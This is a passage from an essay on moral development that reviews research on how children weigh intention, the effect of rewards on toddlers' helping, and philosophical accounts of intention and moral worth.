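The four-year-olds showed no such difference between naughtiness and punishment. The difference appeared at five and grew with age, and adults show it too. Cushman and colleagues describe two nannies who each thoughtlessly leave a baby in a locked car on a hot day. One baby survives because the car's vents happen to be open, and the other dies. People tend to think the nannies acted equally wrongly, but would punish the second much more.

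Cushman and colleagues propose that young children start with a process for identifying who caused a harm and deciding that they should be punished. Children later develop a second process, for judging how wrong an act was from the person's state of mind, and it restrains the first. In support of this, children's judgments of naughtiness statistically accounted for 98% of the link between age and not wanting to punish accidents, whereas their judgments about punishment accounted for only 27% of the link between age and not calling accidents naughty.

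If this theory is right, it is hard to reconcile with a simple conditioning account. If a child learned to excuse accidents by noticing that they bring less punishment, her judgments about punishment should change first. But the four-year-olds and the eight-year-olds were different children, and a statistical pattern across ages can't show that a change in one judgment caused the change in the other.

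Cushman and colleagues suggest that the four-year-olds may condemn attempts because young children react against certain kinds of act, such as pushing, even when nobody falls over. Conditioning could easily produce that reaction in a toddler whose father has often scolded her for pushing. Excusing an accident is harder, because a child who sees a broken mirror has to overrule her first reaction on the grounds that the boy meant no harm.

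Another possibility is that four-year-olds already object to malice itself. Fedra and Schmidt (2018), in *Preschoolers Understand the Moral Dimension of Factual Claims*, had a puppet make obviously false statements, such as calling a spoon a cat. In their second experiment, the false statement always led to harm, but the puppet intended the harm only in some cases. Four- and five-year-olds judged the puppet more harshly when it intended the harm. Few children can have learned an aversion to someone calling a spoon a cat, so an aversion to a familiar bad act doesn't explain this result well.

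### Asking about the person

In *The influence of intention, outcome and question-wording*, Nobes, Panagiotaki and Bartholomew (2016) suspected that some researchers had made children look more interested in outcomes than they were. They repeated two influential studies, by Philip Zelazo and colleagues (1996) and Charles Helwig and colleagues (2001). In one of Helwig's stories, Kevin wants to scare his friend Rob with a tarantula, but the shopkeeper has put a puppy in the box. The researchers then asked, "Is it okay for Kevin to give Rob a puppy?"

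Someone who thinks that Kevin is horrible could still say yes, because there is nothing wrong with giving a friend a puppy. In Helwig's study, 92% of the adults judged acceptability by the outcome alone. It is hard to believe that so many adults think intentions don't matter, so the question was probably flawed.

Nobes and colleagues told the stories to 138 British children aged four to eight and 31 adults. They asked the original question about two stories and a question about the person, such as "Is Kevin good, bad or just okay?", about two others. With the original question, 96% of judgments followed the outcome. With the new one, only 26% did. The percentage that followed intention rose with age:

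| Age | Judgments that followed intention, with the new question |
|---|---|
| 4–5 | 54% |
| 5–6 | 71% |
| 7–8 | 85% |
| Adults | 88% |

Psychologists often measure the size of an effect by *partial eta squared*, which runs from 0 to 1 and estimates the share of variation the effect explains after allowing for other effects. By convention, a value above about 0.14 is large. The new question's effect on how people judged accidents and attempts had a value of 0.83.

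When Nobes and colleagues asked the new question, they also removed the original stories' descriptions of each character as nasty or nice, because these would have given away the answer. They argue that this should have made intentions less noticeable, in which case the true effect of the new wording is even larger.

When a participant wanted to punish an accident or excuse an attempt to do harm, Nobes and colleagues asked a further question, such as whether a girl's parents should tell her off if they found out that she had been trying to stroke the animal she hit. Even the four- and five-year-olds then switched to an answer based on intention 72% of the time. Perhaps they had at first been predicting what parents would do when they discovered the damage. If so, these children already distinguished the punishment people get from the punishment they deserve, which is hard to do if "wrong"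 just means "punished". But as Nobes and colleagues admit, the question may only have reminded the children of what the girl intended.

The same paper casts doubt on part of Cushman's theory. In Cushman's study, 30% of children would punish an accident if they had just said whether the boy was naughty, against 52% of those asked about punishment first, as we would expect if judgments of wrongness restrain punishment. Nobes and colleagues report the opposite from another of their studies, in which participants gave intention more weight in judging punishment when that question came first. It is therefore uncertain whether children learn that accidents are not naughty before they learn not to punish them.

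A child who blames John for the fifteen cups may think he should have opened the door more carefully. If so, she is judging him careless, not ignoring his state of mind. Nobes and two colleagues found in 2009 that children gave intention more weight when they heard that the person had been careful. Adults care about carelessness too. *Mental states* (Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues, 2026) reports that people over about 60 condemn accidents more harshly than younger adults do and are more inclined to see them as negligent.

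### Accidents, mistakes and green elephants

Someone can do harm unintentionally by losing control of her actions or by being wrong about the facts. Proft and Rakoczy (2019), in *The ontogeny of intent-based normative judgments*, used stories to compare these two cases with deliberate harm. A grandmother's flowers need yellow fertiliser and will die if they get blue. In one story, Lisa pours blue fertiliser on them on purpose. In another, Kathrin trips on her way to fetch the yellow fertiliser, and a box of the blue falls on the flowers. In a third, Maja uses a yellow box without knowing that it contains blue fertiliser.

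The participants were 70 five-year-olds, 70 seven-year-olds and 48 adults. Each judged deliberate wrongdoers like Lisa alongside either people who had an accident or people who made a mistake. Adults excused the accident and the mistake equally, while children excused the accident more readily than the mistake (an effect of 0.12). The five-year-olds judged people like Lisa only 0.67 points more harshly than people like Maja, on a scale up to 9, and that difference could be due to chance.

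Maja's case requires more reasoning, because a child has to work out from what Maja believed what she meant to do, and then whether she deserves blame. Proft and Rakoczy tested whether this was the difficulty by asking other five-year-olds, before they judged Maja, whether she had done it intentionally. If a child said yes, the experimenter explained that Maja hadn't known what was in the box. The children who were asked this question first excused mistakes about as much as others excused accidents.

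If a child had missed what Maja knew, the experimenter supplied it in one sentence, so the result doesn't show that five-year-olds can work it out for themselves. But that sentence was enough to change their verdict, without a series of rewards and punishments to teach them that mistakes are forgivable. They must already have had a fairly general idea that people who don't mean harm deserve less blame.

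Proft and Rakoczy also told stories about arbitrary rules, such as a rule that a picture of an elephant may only be painted blue. Intention mattered less when someone painted the elephant green than when someone killed the flowers. The difference was large in adults (0.41) and small in children (0.04), and the five-year-olds showed it only for accidents. Intention may matter less for such rules because we can correct a mistake without blaming anyone. Moving a king two squares is an illegal move in chess even if the player has never learned the rules, and an opponent can point this out without thinking less of her.

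A conditioning theorist could say that parents scold children less for accidental harm than for deliberate harm, but correct them for breaking conventions whatever they intended. That may be true, in which case children would be learning a complicated pattern in how adults react, where the importance of intention depends on the kind of norm.

### When the outcome changes the intention

In 2003 the philosopher Joshua Knobe found that how bad people think an act is can also affect whether they think it was intentional. In his story, the chairman of a company hears that a new programme will make money and also harm the environment. He says he doesn't care about the environment and goes ahead. Most people say he harmed it intentionally. But if the programme will *help* the environment, and he is just as indifferent, most people say he didn't help it intentionally. This difference is known as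 the *side-effect effect*.

Earlier studies had apparently found the effect in children, but the good and bad versions of their stories were worded differently. A boy who brought a girl a frog that would upset her did it "anyway", while a boy whose frog would please her did it "just for himself". The first description makes the boy sound more aware of her feelings. Rakoczy, Behne and colleagues (2015), in *The Side-Effect Effect in Children Is Robust*, removed this difference and tested 54 children aged four and five. In one of their stories, Anna wants to let a mouse out of its cage and knows that a bunny will come out too. This will make baby Timmy happy in one version and frighten him in the other, and Anna says she doesn't care what happens with him.

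Children were more likely to say that Anna had acted intentionally if Timmy was frightened. They were also more likely to say this when the only harm was that the bunny broke an arbitrary rule of "Filla Land" that bunnies shouldn't run around the room. The effect across both kinds of norm was 0.13.

Rakoczy and colleagues prefer the explanation that we learn more about a person when she breaks a norm than when she keeps it. Someone who keeps a norm may do so only because it is the norm, whereas someone who knowingly breaks it has shown that she was willing to. Another explanation is that people exaggerate Anna's intention because they want to blame her, but the escaped bunny in Filla Land had a similar effect even though it was unlikely to outrage anyone.

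The side-effect effect makes moral learning look more complicated. On Nichols's account, children must know which harms people intended before they can learn rules against intended harm. If they partly use norms to decide what was intentional, they must be learning about norms and minds at the same time. But the effect doesn't mean that children decide what people intended by looking at the damage. Anna knew what would happen and went ahead, and it is debatable whether that counts as doing it intentionally, but there is no such doubt about Kathrin's fall.

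### Babies, helpers and hinderers

If four-year-olds already condemn failed attempts, some sensitivity to what people are trying to do must start earlier. In 2007 Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom reported finding it in babies. In their puppet show, a climber tried to get up a steep hill. A helper bumped it up and a hinderer bumped it down. At both six and ten months, most babies reached for the helper rather than the hinderer. Most also chose the helper over a neutral character, and the neutral character over the hinderer.

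Hamlin and her colleagues concluded that the ability to judge others by how they treat people is innate. *Social Evaluation or Simple Association?* (Scarf, Imuta and colleagues, 2012) offers a much simpler explanation, similar to Pavlovian conditioning. The climber bounced up and down after it was helped, and babies may like bouncing and anything they associate with it. In *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*, Hamlin (2015) replied with new experiments that tested the bouncing against a social cue. She found that babies' preferences depended on whether the climber looked towards its goal, not on whether it bounced.

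Infants may not reliably prefer helpers to hinderers. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, repeated the study with detailed advice from Hamlin, and only 16 of their 32 infants reached for the helper. Lucca, Yuen and colleagues, in *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, then organised a replication in which dozens of laboratories tested hundreds of babies and didn't find the preference either.

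Hamlin's group still thinks the preference is real. Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026), in *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, point out that it still appears in analyses that pool all the studies, including those that failed to find it. They also ran three new experiments over video calls, with 141 babies in total. In the first, the babies looked more at a puppet that always returned a lost ball than at one that always took it away. But when one puppet did the opposite of its usual action one time in five, the babies showed no reliable preference.

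The large replication is better evidence than the pooled analyses, because journals have tended to publish small studies that found an effect and reject those that didn't. Looking at a puppet is also a weaker sign of approval than reaching for it. Basing a theory of moral development on this preference would be unwise until researchers know when it appears.

Even a solid preference for helpers wouldn't show that babies judge by intention, since the helper both meant well and succeeded. To find out, researchers need puppets that try to help and fail. Nobes and colleagues cite a 2013 study in which Hamlin reported that eight-month-olds preferred well-intentioned characters to successful ones. Because the simpler preference for helpers is in doubt, this result needs replicating too.

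### Societies that give intention less weight

Adults in some societies give intention less weight than adults in others do, so judging mostly by intention, as Piaget's older children did, may not be the natural end of moral development. In 2016 the anthropologist Clark Barrett and colleagues compared ten communities. According to Kupfer and colleagues, people in Los Angeles and rural Ukraine paid more attention to a wrongdoer's state of mind than people in eight small-scale societies with close kinship ties did. The weight people gave to intention also varied from case to case within every society, so we can't sort societies simply by whether their people consider intentions.

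Kupfer and colleagues suggest that knowing people's intentions is less useful where people can't choose whom they live and work with. Where a whole group is responsible for what its members do, asking who caused a death may also keep the peace more easily than arguing about whether it was murder. Some Pacific societies hold that nobody can really know another person's thoughts. But the Turkana, East African herders who raid cattle, discuss whether a man deserted a raid out of cowardice before they punish him.

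People in industrial societies sometimes ignore intention as well. In England, a driver who is over the alcohol limit is guilty whether or not he meant to be, and someone who breaks a contract is generally liable whatever her reasons were. The usual justifications are that intentions are hard to prove and that such rules make people more careful. So giving intention less weight can be a reasonable choice, and isn't necessarily a sign of childish morality.

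### Could reward teach it?

If children learned from adults' reactions how much intention matters, the differences between societies would be easy to explain. Suppose a girl's parents scold at a strength of −1 for a deliberate breakage, −0.4 for an accident and −0.6 for a failed attempt. She keeps one value for "something broke" and another for "someone meant to break it", and adds whichever apply to predict the scolding. If she corrects the values she used whenever her prediction is wrong, they will settle at −0.4 for the breakage and −0.6 for the intention. In a family that scolds at −1 for any breakage and ignores intention, she would learn −1 for the breakage and 0 for the intention.

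So reward and punishment could teach a child to care about intention, as long as the adults who punish her care about it. But as with theft, she must already be able to tell intended acts from unintended ones, and these sums don't explain how she does that.

She might not need adults to react in the right way. Kupfer and colleagues argue that people pay attention to intentions because intentions predict behaviour. A boy who tripped and knocked her over will probably be safe to play with tomorrow, whereas a boy who pushed her may do it again. If she avoids both, she loses a friend for no reason. She could learn this from what happens to her in the playground, much as Piaget thought children learn about intention from dealing with one another. She would still be learning partly from bad outcomes, but what she learns is a way of understanding people, which she can apply to someone like Maja,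 whom she has only just heard about.

Judging people by their intentions is different from having intentions. A one-year-old who crawls across the room to get a biscuit has an intention, years before she can excuse anyone for an accident. Nora, who returned the purse for praise, might excuse Kathrin and Maja and condemn Kevin for the tarantula he meant to give. Her answers would show that she understands what other people are trying to do, but they wouldn't show why she gives back purses. Similarly, if its developers trained the station robot to tell accidents from attempts, it could judge every story correctly and we still wouldn't know whether it intends anything when it picks up a purse.

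## Intention and motive in one's own action

A hungry rat that presses a lever for food has a goal, and so does a six-year-old who returns a purse for praise. If intention separates moral action from conditioned behaviour, it must therefore involve more than having a goal. Philosophers have proposed several accounts of what else it involves, and psychologists have studied why very young children help.

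### The question "Why?"

In *Intention* (1957), the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe proposed that an act is intentional if the question "Why?" applies to it, in the sense that asks for a reason for acting. If someone asks Sam why he is running along the platform, he can say, "To give that woman her purse." If someone asks why he is standing on her scarf, he may say that he didn't know he was, and then the question doesn't apply. It also doesn't apply if he can name only a cause, such as a whistle that made him jump. Anscombe thought the question still applies if he answers "No particular reason," just as the question of how much money you have in your pocket still applies if the answer is "none."

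An act can be intentional under one description and unintentional under another. Sam may be blocking a porter's way with the same movements that return the purse, but he only means to return the purse. We can also find out the plan behind an act by repeatedly asking "Why?". Nora and Sam are both running to catch the woman so that they can hand over the purse. Their answers differ only at the next "Why?", when Nora says that she wants praise and Sam says that the woman has to get home. Anscombe would count these aims as further intentions, though most people would call them motives. Whether intention distinguishes Nora from Sam therefore depends on how many times we ask "Why?".

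Some conditioned behaviour fails Anscombe's test. If past scoldings make Nora draw back from an unfamiliar purse, she may have no reason to give for it. But returning a purse for praise passes easily. The clerk's habit also passes, because she can say that the purse belongs to the customer even if she didn't think about it at the time.

Anscombe thought that an agent can have an intention without being able to express it, as a cat does when it stalks a bird. People who can give reasons for their actions may also be wrong about them. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who had chosen between four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers tended to prefer the pair on the far right, but when asked for their reasons, none mentioned its position.

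### Having a reason and acting on it

Nora probably has Sam's reason as well as her own. She would rather the woman got home, and she knows that returning the purse will help. In *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963), the American philosopher Donald Davidson argued that someone acts *because* of a reason, rather than merely having it, only if the reason causes the act. On his account, a reason is a desire for something together with a belief that the act will help to bring it about. Nora's wish for praise, not her mild goodwill towards the woman, causes her to run.

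Davidson later found a problem with his own answer. Suppose a climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought horrifies him so much that his hands shake and the rope slips. His desire and belief have caused the movement they gave him a reason to make, but he didn't drop the man intentionally. Philosophers call this a *deviant causal chain*. Davidson concluded that a reason must cause an act "in the right way", and he doubted that anyone could fully define the right way.

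A common proposal is that the reason must keep guiding the act. If the woman turns left, Sam turns left too, whereas the climber's fingers would have slipped wherever the other man was hanging. Harry Frankfurt made guidance central to his account of action in 1978, but he thought that even a spider guides its legs as it walks. Guidance can explain why the climber isn't to blame for dropping the man, but it doesn't distinguish Sam, Nora and a spider from one another.

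### A rat with a goal

Rats meet a fairly demanding standard for acting on a goal. Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson suggested in 1990 that an animal's action is intentional if it depends on both a desire for the outcome and a belief that the action produces it. Experimenters can test for the desire through outcome devaluation, for example by letting rats eat until they are full, after which some stop pressing a lever that delivers food. They can test for the belief by delivering the food just as often when the rat doesn't press. Rats then press less, which suggests that they had been pressing because it produced food.

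These rats learned to press because they were rewarded for it, so their behaviour is conditioned, but by this standard it is also intentional. Intention alone therefore can't separate moral action from conditioning.

Davidson thought that only creatures with language have beliefs, so he would have objected that rats have none. But if he was right, a one-year-old who crawls towards a biscuit has no intentions either. Requiring language also wouldn't help to pick out moral action, since Leo can speak and he returns the purse to get a banknote.

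### Paid to save a life

If the difference lies in motive, we need to know which motives matter and what they matter for. In *Utilitarianism*, Mill says that someone who saves a person from drowning does what is right, whether they act from duty or in the hope of being paid. He thought people do most good actions from motives other than duty, and saw nothing wrong with that.

Mill treated the tyrant's rescue differently, as the first step towards torture. But the paid rescuer's plan also has a second step, collecting the money, so Mill needs a reason to include the torture in the description of the act and leave out the payment. He could say that the tyrant plans to do something further to the man he saves, while the paid rescuer plans nothing that would harm him.

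Jensen and colleagues give an example that includes both kinds of case. Someone carrying a stranger's suitcase off a train may want to help, to steal the suitcase, or to impress the stranger and get a date. He may even do it out of spite, if the stranger has just struggled to get it onto the train. The thief plans to do something different with the suitcase, but the person who wants a date may carry it just as far as the kind person would and put it down in the same place.

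Immanuel Kant thought that motive determines whether a right act has moral worth. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he describes a shopkeeper who charges everyone the same price, even a child. If the shopkeeper does this because a reputation for honesty is good for business, he does what duty requires, but not because duty requires it, so his act has no moral worth.

Kant's next example is a problem for Sam. Some people enjoy making others happy and help them out of sympathy, without any selfish aim. Kant says that their actions deserve praise and encouragement but have no true moral worth, because sympathy leads to the right act only by chance. He contrasts them with a man whose grief has left him without sympathy, but who still helps because he ought to.

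Barbara Herman illustrated Kant's worry in 1981. You see someone struggling with a heavy load at the back door of an art museum late at night, and you feel sorry for him and help, although he is a thief. Similarly, if Sam saw a pickpocket drop a stolen purse, he might feel sorry for the pickpocket and give it back to him.

This is a good objection to relying on sympathy alone, but acting from duty also raises a problem. Bain and Eysenck thought that punishment produces the feeling of being bound by rules. If a child feels bound to return purses only because people scolded her for keeping things, the motive that looks most like duty may be the easiest to explain by conditioning. Kant would reply that acting from duty means acting on a principle that one's own reason endorses, and that a trained feeling of obligation isn't the same thing. That reply protects his theory, but it sets a standard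 that is much harder for a young child to meet.

### Huckleberry Finn's conscience

Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn travels down the Mississippi with Jim, who is escaping from slavery. Huck believes that helping Jim is stealing from the woman who claims to own him, and his conscience torments him. He sets off to report Jim, but when two men ask who is on the raft, he lies to protect Jim. Afterwards he thinks he has done wrong.

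On Kant's view, Huck's act seems to lack moral worth because he believes that duty requires the opposite. Nomy Arpaly argued in *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003) that he still deserves praise. Through talking with Jim and sharing his hopes and fears, Huck has come to see him as a person much like himself. That moves him to lie, and it also makes protecting Jim right. Huck doesn't have to think of it as a moral reason. If he had lied only because the two men frightened him, Arpaly would not give him the same credit.

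Huck is a little like Eysenck's child of thieves. He got his conscience from a slaveholding society, and it worked as it was supposed to when it made him feel guilty about helping Jim. A reader who trusted Huck's sense of duty over his sympathy would have wanted him to turn Jim in.

Julia Markovits developed a general version of this idea in *Acting for the Right Reasons* (2010). On her view, an action has moral worth if the agent's basic reasons for doing it are the same as the basic reasons that make it right. Returning the purse is right because it belongs to the woman and she needs it. Sam returns it for those reasons, so his act has moral worth even if he has never heard the word "duty". Nora and Leo act for other reasons, so their acts do not.

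For Markovits, an act can have moral worth even if its motive would have given way in other circumstances. She imagines a man who risks his life to save strangers but would have abandoned them if his dog had needed rescuing at the same time. His act still has moral worth because the reason he actually acted on was good. So a child who helps today may be acting from real concern, even if a toy would distract them from helping tomorrow.

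Some philosophers think Arpaly and Markovits require too little for moral credit. Zoë Johnson King argued in 2020 that someone who responds to what makes an act right, without knowing that it does, does the right thing by accident. Huck's loyalty might also have led him to help Jim rob somebody. Markovits can answer that Huck would then have been acting on a reason that didn't make the act right, so he would have earned no credit. That answers the robbery case, but Johnson King could still say that Huck has no way of telling the two cases apart.

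### Does intention affect what one may do?

Judith Jarvis Thomson thought that whether someone may do a thing does not depend on his intention. In *Self-Defense* (1991), she imagines a pilot who asks whether he may bomb a munitions factory when the bombing will also kill children nearby. It would be absurd to tell him that it depends on whether he would be aiming at the children's deaths or merely foreseeing them. He needs to consider what is at stake and who will die, and looking into his own mind won't help. She thought that people confuse whether someone may do a thing with whether doing it shows that he is a bad person.

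T. M. Scanlon took a similar view in *Moral Dimensions* (2008). He distinguishes the *permissibility* of an act from its *meaning*, the significance that the agent's reasons give it for other people. If you learn that a friend visited you in hospital only to impress someone else, you have cause to reconsider the friendship, but his visit was still permissible. Scanlon allows some exceptions where intention does affect permissibility. For example, it is usually wrong to promise something that you don't intend to do.

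The experiments on how people judge others partly fit Thomson and Scanlon's view that intention is irrelevant to permissibility. Most of the adults Helwig asked about Kevin and the tarantula said it was okay for Kevin to give Rob a puppy. Thomson and Scanlon could say those adults answered a question about permissibility correctly. But people also think it worse to drop a man through a trapdoor to stop a trolley than to divert the trolley onto him. If Thomson and Scanlon are right, either this judgment is mistaken or something other than intention justifies it, such as that the plan works only if the man's body is in the way.

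If Thomson and Scanlon are right, returning the purse is equally permissible for Nora, Sam, Leo and the robot, and calling their behaviour "merely conditioned" is not an objection to what any of them did. It could still be an objection to giving them credit, so the original argument, which is about whether they are moral agents, remains unresolved.

### What to add to a goal

Two additions to bare intention look promising. One is *a grasp of the reason as a reason*. An agent with this grasp sees that the woman's need counts in favour of returning the purse, and can weigh it against other considerations or see when it doesn't apply, as with the actress on the stage. Christine Korsgaard argued in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996) that humans, unlike other animals, can step back from an impulse and ask whether it gives them a reason to act.

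The lever-pressing rat lacks this ability, and so do toddlers, by Nailer's estimates. It is also hard to credit Arpaly's Huck with it, because he thinks his reasons for protecting Jim are bad ones. Nora can explain exactly why she wants praise and whether she would give it up for an ice cream, but being able to explain her reasons doesn't make them moral.

The other addition is *concern for the person*, which means wanting her to be all right for her own sake. Nora, as first described, and Leo both lack it, but Huck has it and a two-year-old might too.

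| | Has a goal | Grasps a reason as a reason | Acts from concern for the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rat pressing for food | Yes | No | No |
| Helpful two-year-old | Yes | Probably not | Disputed |
| Nora | Yes | Yes | No |
| Huck | Yes | Yes, but not as a moral one | Yes |
| Sam | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Concern for the person has drawbacks too. It can lead someone to help a museum thief, and it doesn't explain why anyone should follow a norm that protects nobody in particular, such as the rules of chess. Other animals may have it too. *Spontaneous Altruism by Chimpanzees and Young Children* describes a test in which chimpanzees had to climb into a raceway two and a half metres up to fetch an object for someone, while infants had to get past obstacles. Both kept helping without any reward. In 2011 Inbal Ben-Ami Bartal, Jean Decety and Peggy Mason found that rats learned to open a container to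 free a trapped companion, though later researchers suggested that the rats just wanted company. Hepach and Tomasello (2025), in *Instrumental helping motivations of children and chimpanzees*, argue that children and chimpanzees often help in similar ways but from importantly different motives.

A reasonable compromise is that concern may be enough for a child to act for a moral reason, but she also needs some grasp of reasons to be answerable for her conduct. A toddler who brings a crying boy his truck could then deserve a little credit without being fully responsible for taking it away again. But this depends on whether toddlers act from concern, which we can't learn by asking them.

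### Paying toddlers to help

Warneken and Tomasello (2008), in *Extrinsic rewards undermine altruistic tendencies in 20-month-olds*, rewarded some children for helping and then stopped the rewards. An experimenter sat at a desk, dropped things such as a pen or a paper ball, and reached for them without success. Each child helped five times. The experimenter gave some children a toy cube each time and told them, "For this, you get a cube." The cubes were worth having because a child could drop them into a machine that jingled. She thanked and praised other children, and took the object from the rest without reward or praise.

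The 36 children who reached this point, 12 in each group, then had nine more chances to help, without cubes or praise. To make helping less convenient, the researchers put a musical toy with lights in the opposite corner of the room.

| How the experimenter had responded | Later trials on which children helped |
|---|---|
| Toy cube | 53% |
| Praise | 81% |
| No response | 89% |

In a classic 1973 experiment, Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett found that preschoolers who liked drawing drew less in their free time after drawing for a promised prize. Psychologists call this the *overjustification effect*. One explanation is that a child who does something for a reward comes to see it as merely a way of getting the reward.

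The simple prediction-error rule gives the wrong result here. Suppose that helping is already worth 0.5 to a child because she enjoys it, and that a cube adds another 0.5. With a learning rate of 0.3, five rewarded acts raise the value of helping to about 0.92. When the cubes stop, the value should drift back towards 0.5, but never fall below the value for a child who got no cubes. The rewarded children should therefore have helped at least as often as the others.

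However, a conditioning theorist could explain this differently. In the 1940s Leo Crespi found that rats whose food reward had shrunk ran towards it more slowly than rats that had only ever had the small reward. Something like disappointment could have put the toddlers off helping too.

Ulber, Hamann and Tomasello (2016), in *Extrinsic Rewards Diminish Costly Sharing in 3-Year-Olds*, found a similar effect in 96 older children. In their first study, a child and a puppet pulled a rope together to get marbles, but the child got three and the puppet one. The puppet gave some children a present for sharing a marble, then said there would be no more presents. Those children later shared fewer marbles than the others. When the children got six stickers of their own, five of the 16 rewarded children refused to share any, compared with one of the 16 the puppet had praised and none of the 16 who got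 no special response.

The children might have been taking revenge on the puppet for its meanness, so in the second study the experimenter, rather than the puppet, gave the presents. Rewards still reduced sharing. Revenge is therefore a poor explanation, though a disappointed child may be less generous to everybody.

Rewards don't always reduce helping. *Preschoolers' Helping Motivations* cites an earlier study in which more four- and five-year-olds helped when someone promised them a reward. A promise can increase helping while the reward is on offer and still leave the child less willing to help afterwards. *Las recompensas extrínsecas y las tendencias altruistas* (2024) replicated the toddler experiment with four-year-olds, and none of the rewarded children stopped helping altogether. This is weak evidence against the effect, since only two of the 12 rewarded toddlers in the original study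 had stopped altogether.

The main difficulty is that when a reward reduces children's interest in an activity, this does not show whether their original motive was moral. Lepper's preschoolers showed the effect, and they had been drawing for fun. If rewards also reduce helping, children were probably helping for something other than the reward, but that could have been the fun of joining in.

The toddlers may also have had plenty of earlier encouragement. *Happily Unhelpful*, a study of helping at home, reports that parents often praise even the youngest helpers. One mother of a 23-month-old said of her son's help, "it is usually unhelpful, but I praise him for helping anyway". *The Social Origins of Human Prosociality* argues that babies first take part in other people's activities without meaning to benefit anyone, and that the intention to help develops over the second year. So these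 experiments don't rule out that reward plays a part in helping. Praise did much less damage than cubes, though, so Sam's parents can tell him that he is kind without necessarily making him like Nora.

### Relief when someone else helps

A child who helps to get credit should be disappointed when another child helps first, while a child who wants the person to be helped should be relieved. Hepach, Vaish and Tomasello (2012), in *Young Children Are Intrinsically Motivated to See Others Helped*, looked for this difference in 36 two-year-olds by measuring their pupils, which widen with arousal.

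Each child saw a man drop a can he needed for a tower, or a crayon he needed for a drawing, and reach for it in mild distress. In one group, the child could pick it up for him. In a second, a parent held the child back and nobody helped. In a third, a parent held the child back and another adult helped. Before and after these events, the researchers measured the child's pupils while the child watched the same neutral pictures of bubbles.

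When nobody had helped, the children's pupils were on average 11% wider than before. The increase was only 4% when someone had helped, whether it was the child or the other adult. The children seemed to care that the man got his crayon, and it didn't seem to matter who gave it to him.

Pupils also widen when people are surprised, pay closer attention or try to remember something, so we can't tell from the measurement what the children felt. Pletti, Scheel and Paulus (2017), in *Intrinsic Altruism or Social Motivation*, suggest several other explanations. The children may have wanted to join in with the man, or adopted his goal of finishing the tower as their own, or disliked seeing things out of place. They may just have been keeping an unfinished task in mind.

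*Young Children Want to See Others Get the Help They Need* (Hepach, Vaish and colleagues, 2016) tested whether children only want things back in order. Children's arousal increased when they saw one adult respond wrongly to another adult's need, but not in a comparison where no one needed help. In another experiment in the paper, children with wider pupils were quicker to help. But Pletti and colleagues point out that the adult needed only six of the 12 objects on the floor. Wider pupils predicted how quickly children picked up an object, whether or not he needed it, and many children kept going after picking up everything he needed. This looks more like playing a game with the adult than concern for his need.

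Pletti and colleagues also discuss a later study in which children thought they had spilled water on an adult's things. These children stayed more aroused if someone else handed over the towel, which Pletti and colleagues take as evidence that the children were worried about themselves. That conclusion seems hasty, because someone who has broken a neighbour's window may want to pay for it personally and still care about the neighbour. On Hoffman's account of guilt, wanting to repair the harm oneself is one way concern for a victim develops.

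An older objection is that a child may help only to relieve her own distress. If the sight of someone struggling is unpleasant, she has a selfish reason to end it, and she will be relieved no matter who does so. The psychologist Daniel Batson and his colleagues tested this on adults in 1981. Participants watched a woman receive what they thought were electric shocks, and could offer to take her place. When they were free to stop watching, most of those who felt little empathy declined, but most of those who felt more empathy offered to take the shocks. The two-year-olds in the pupil experiment had no easy way to leave, so their relief could have come from concern for the other person or from the end of their own distress.

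### Being watched

Concern for one's reputation seems to appear later. *Toddlers Help Anonymously* (2016) describes earlier findings that toddlers help whether or not anyone is watching or thanks them, and even when the person who needs help is facing away and doesn't know she needs it.

In *Five-Year Olds, but Not Chimpanzees, Attempt to Manage Their Reputations*, Engelmann, Herrmann and Tomasello (2012) tested 96 five-year-olds with sticker sheets. Half were one star short of completing their own sheet and could take one from a sheet meant for the next child. The other half had a spare star, which they could keep or leave for the next child, who was missing one. Each child was either alone or in the room with a slightly older child from another group at the same day-care centre. The next child wasn't there, and the observer had no authority to punish anyone.

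| | Alone | Watched |
|---|---|---|
| Children took a star that wasn't theirs | 24% of trials | 4% of trials |
| Children gave away their spare star | 11% of trials | 28% of trials |

The difference in stealing was statistically reliable, but the difference in giving could be due to chance (p = 0.07, in a test that looked only for an effect in the predicted direction).

In a similar test with food, 14 chimpanzees helped on 36% of trials when no other chimpanzee was watching and on 34% when the dominant male was. The similar rates show only that the chimpanzees weren't helping to impress him. Likewise, a two-year-old who helps whether or not anyone is watching may be acting out of concern, or because she finds picking things up fun.

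The five-year-olds left the other child's star alone on about three-quarters of the trials when nobody was watching. This looks like internalization and is close to the test of Nora on an empty platform. But the experimenter came back after each trial, so a child might have expected him to notice a missing star.

Later studies suggest the audience effect is real but modest. Live Science reports another experiment from 2012 in which five-year-olds shared more stickers when they knew others would see what they gave. In *If she watches, I will share*, Christner, Sticker and colleagues gave six balloons each to 156 children aged five to eight, to keep or share. Some thought another child was watching over a video link, some had another child in the room who could share with them later, some saw themselves on a screen, and some were unobserved. The main planned comparison narrowly missed statistical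 significance (p = 0.060). When the researchers combined the two groups with an observer, those children had given away 2.46 balloons on average, compared with 1.98 for the unobserved group (p = 0.019). Seeing themselves on a screen made no difference. *Does observability affect prosociality?*, which pools 134 results from 117 papers, reports an average correlation of only 0.14 between being observed and helping or sharing.

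Hepach, Engelmann and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence for a developmental shift in the motivation underlying helping*, compared two-year-olds and five-year-olds in a sample of 64 children. They used a motion sensor to measure how upright the children's chests were as they walked away, since people tend to stand taller when they are pleased. The two-year-olds' posture was almost identical whether they had helped an adult themselves or watched someone else do it. The five-year-olds stood about half a centimetre taller when they had helped than when they had watched. But the study had no condition in which nobody helped, so the two-year-olds could have been equally pleased in both cases or equally indifferent.

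In a second experiment, 59 five-year-olds stood taller after picking up an absent adult's fallen vase if other adults were in the room. They also stood taller after finishing their own picture in front of those adults. Five-year-olds may be pleased to be seen doing something well, whether or not it helps anyone.

A person can want to be seen doing well and still care about other people. The unobserved children in Christner and colleagues' study, who were behind a screen, still gave about a third of their balloons to an absent child. A five-year-old on the platform may be moved by the woman's trouble, as Sam is, and also run a little faster because her friends are watching.

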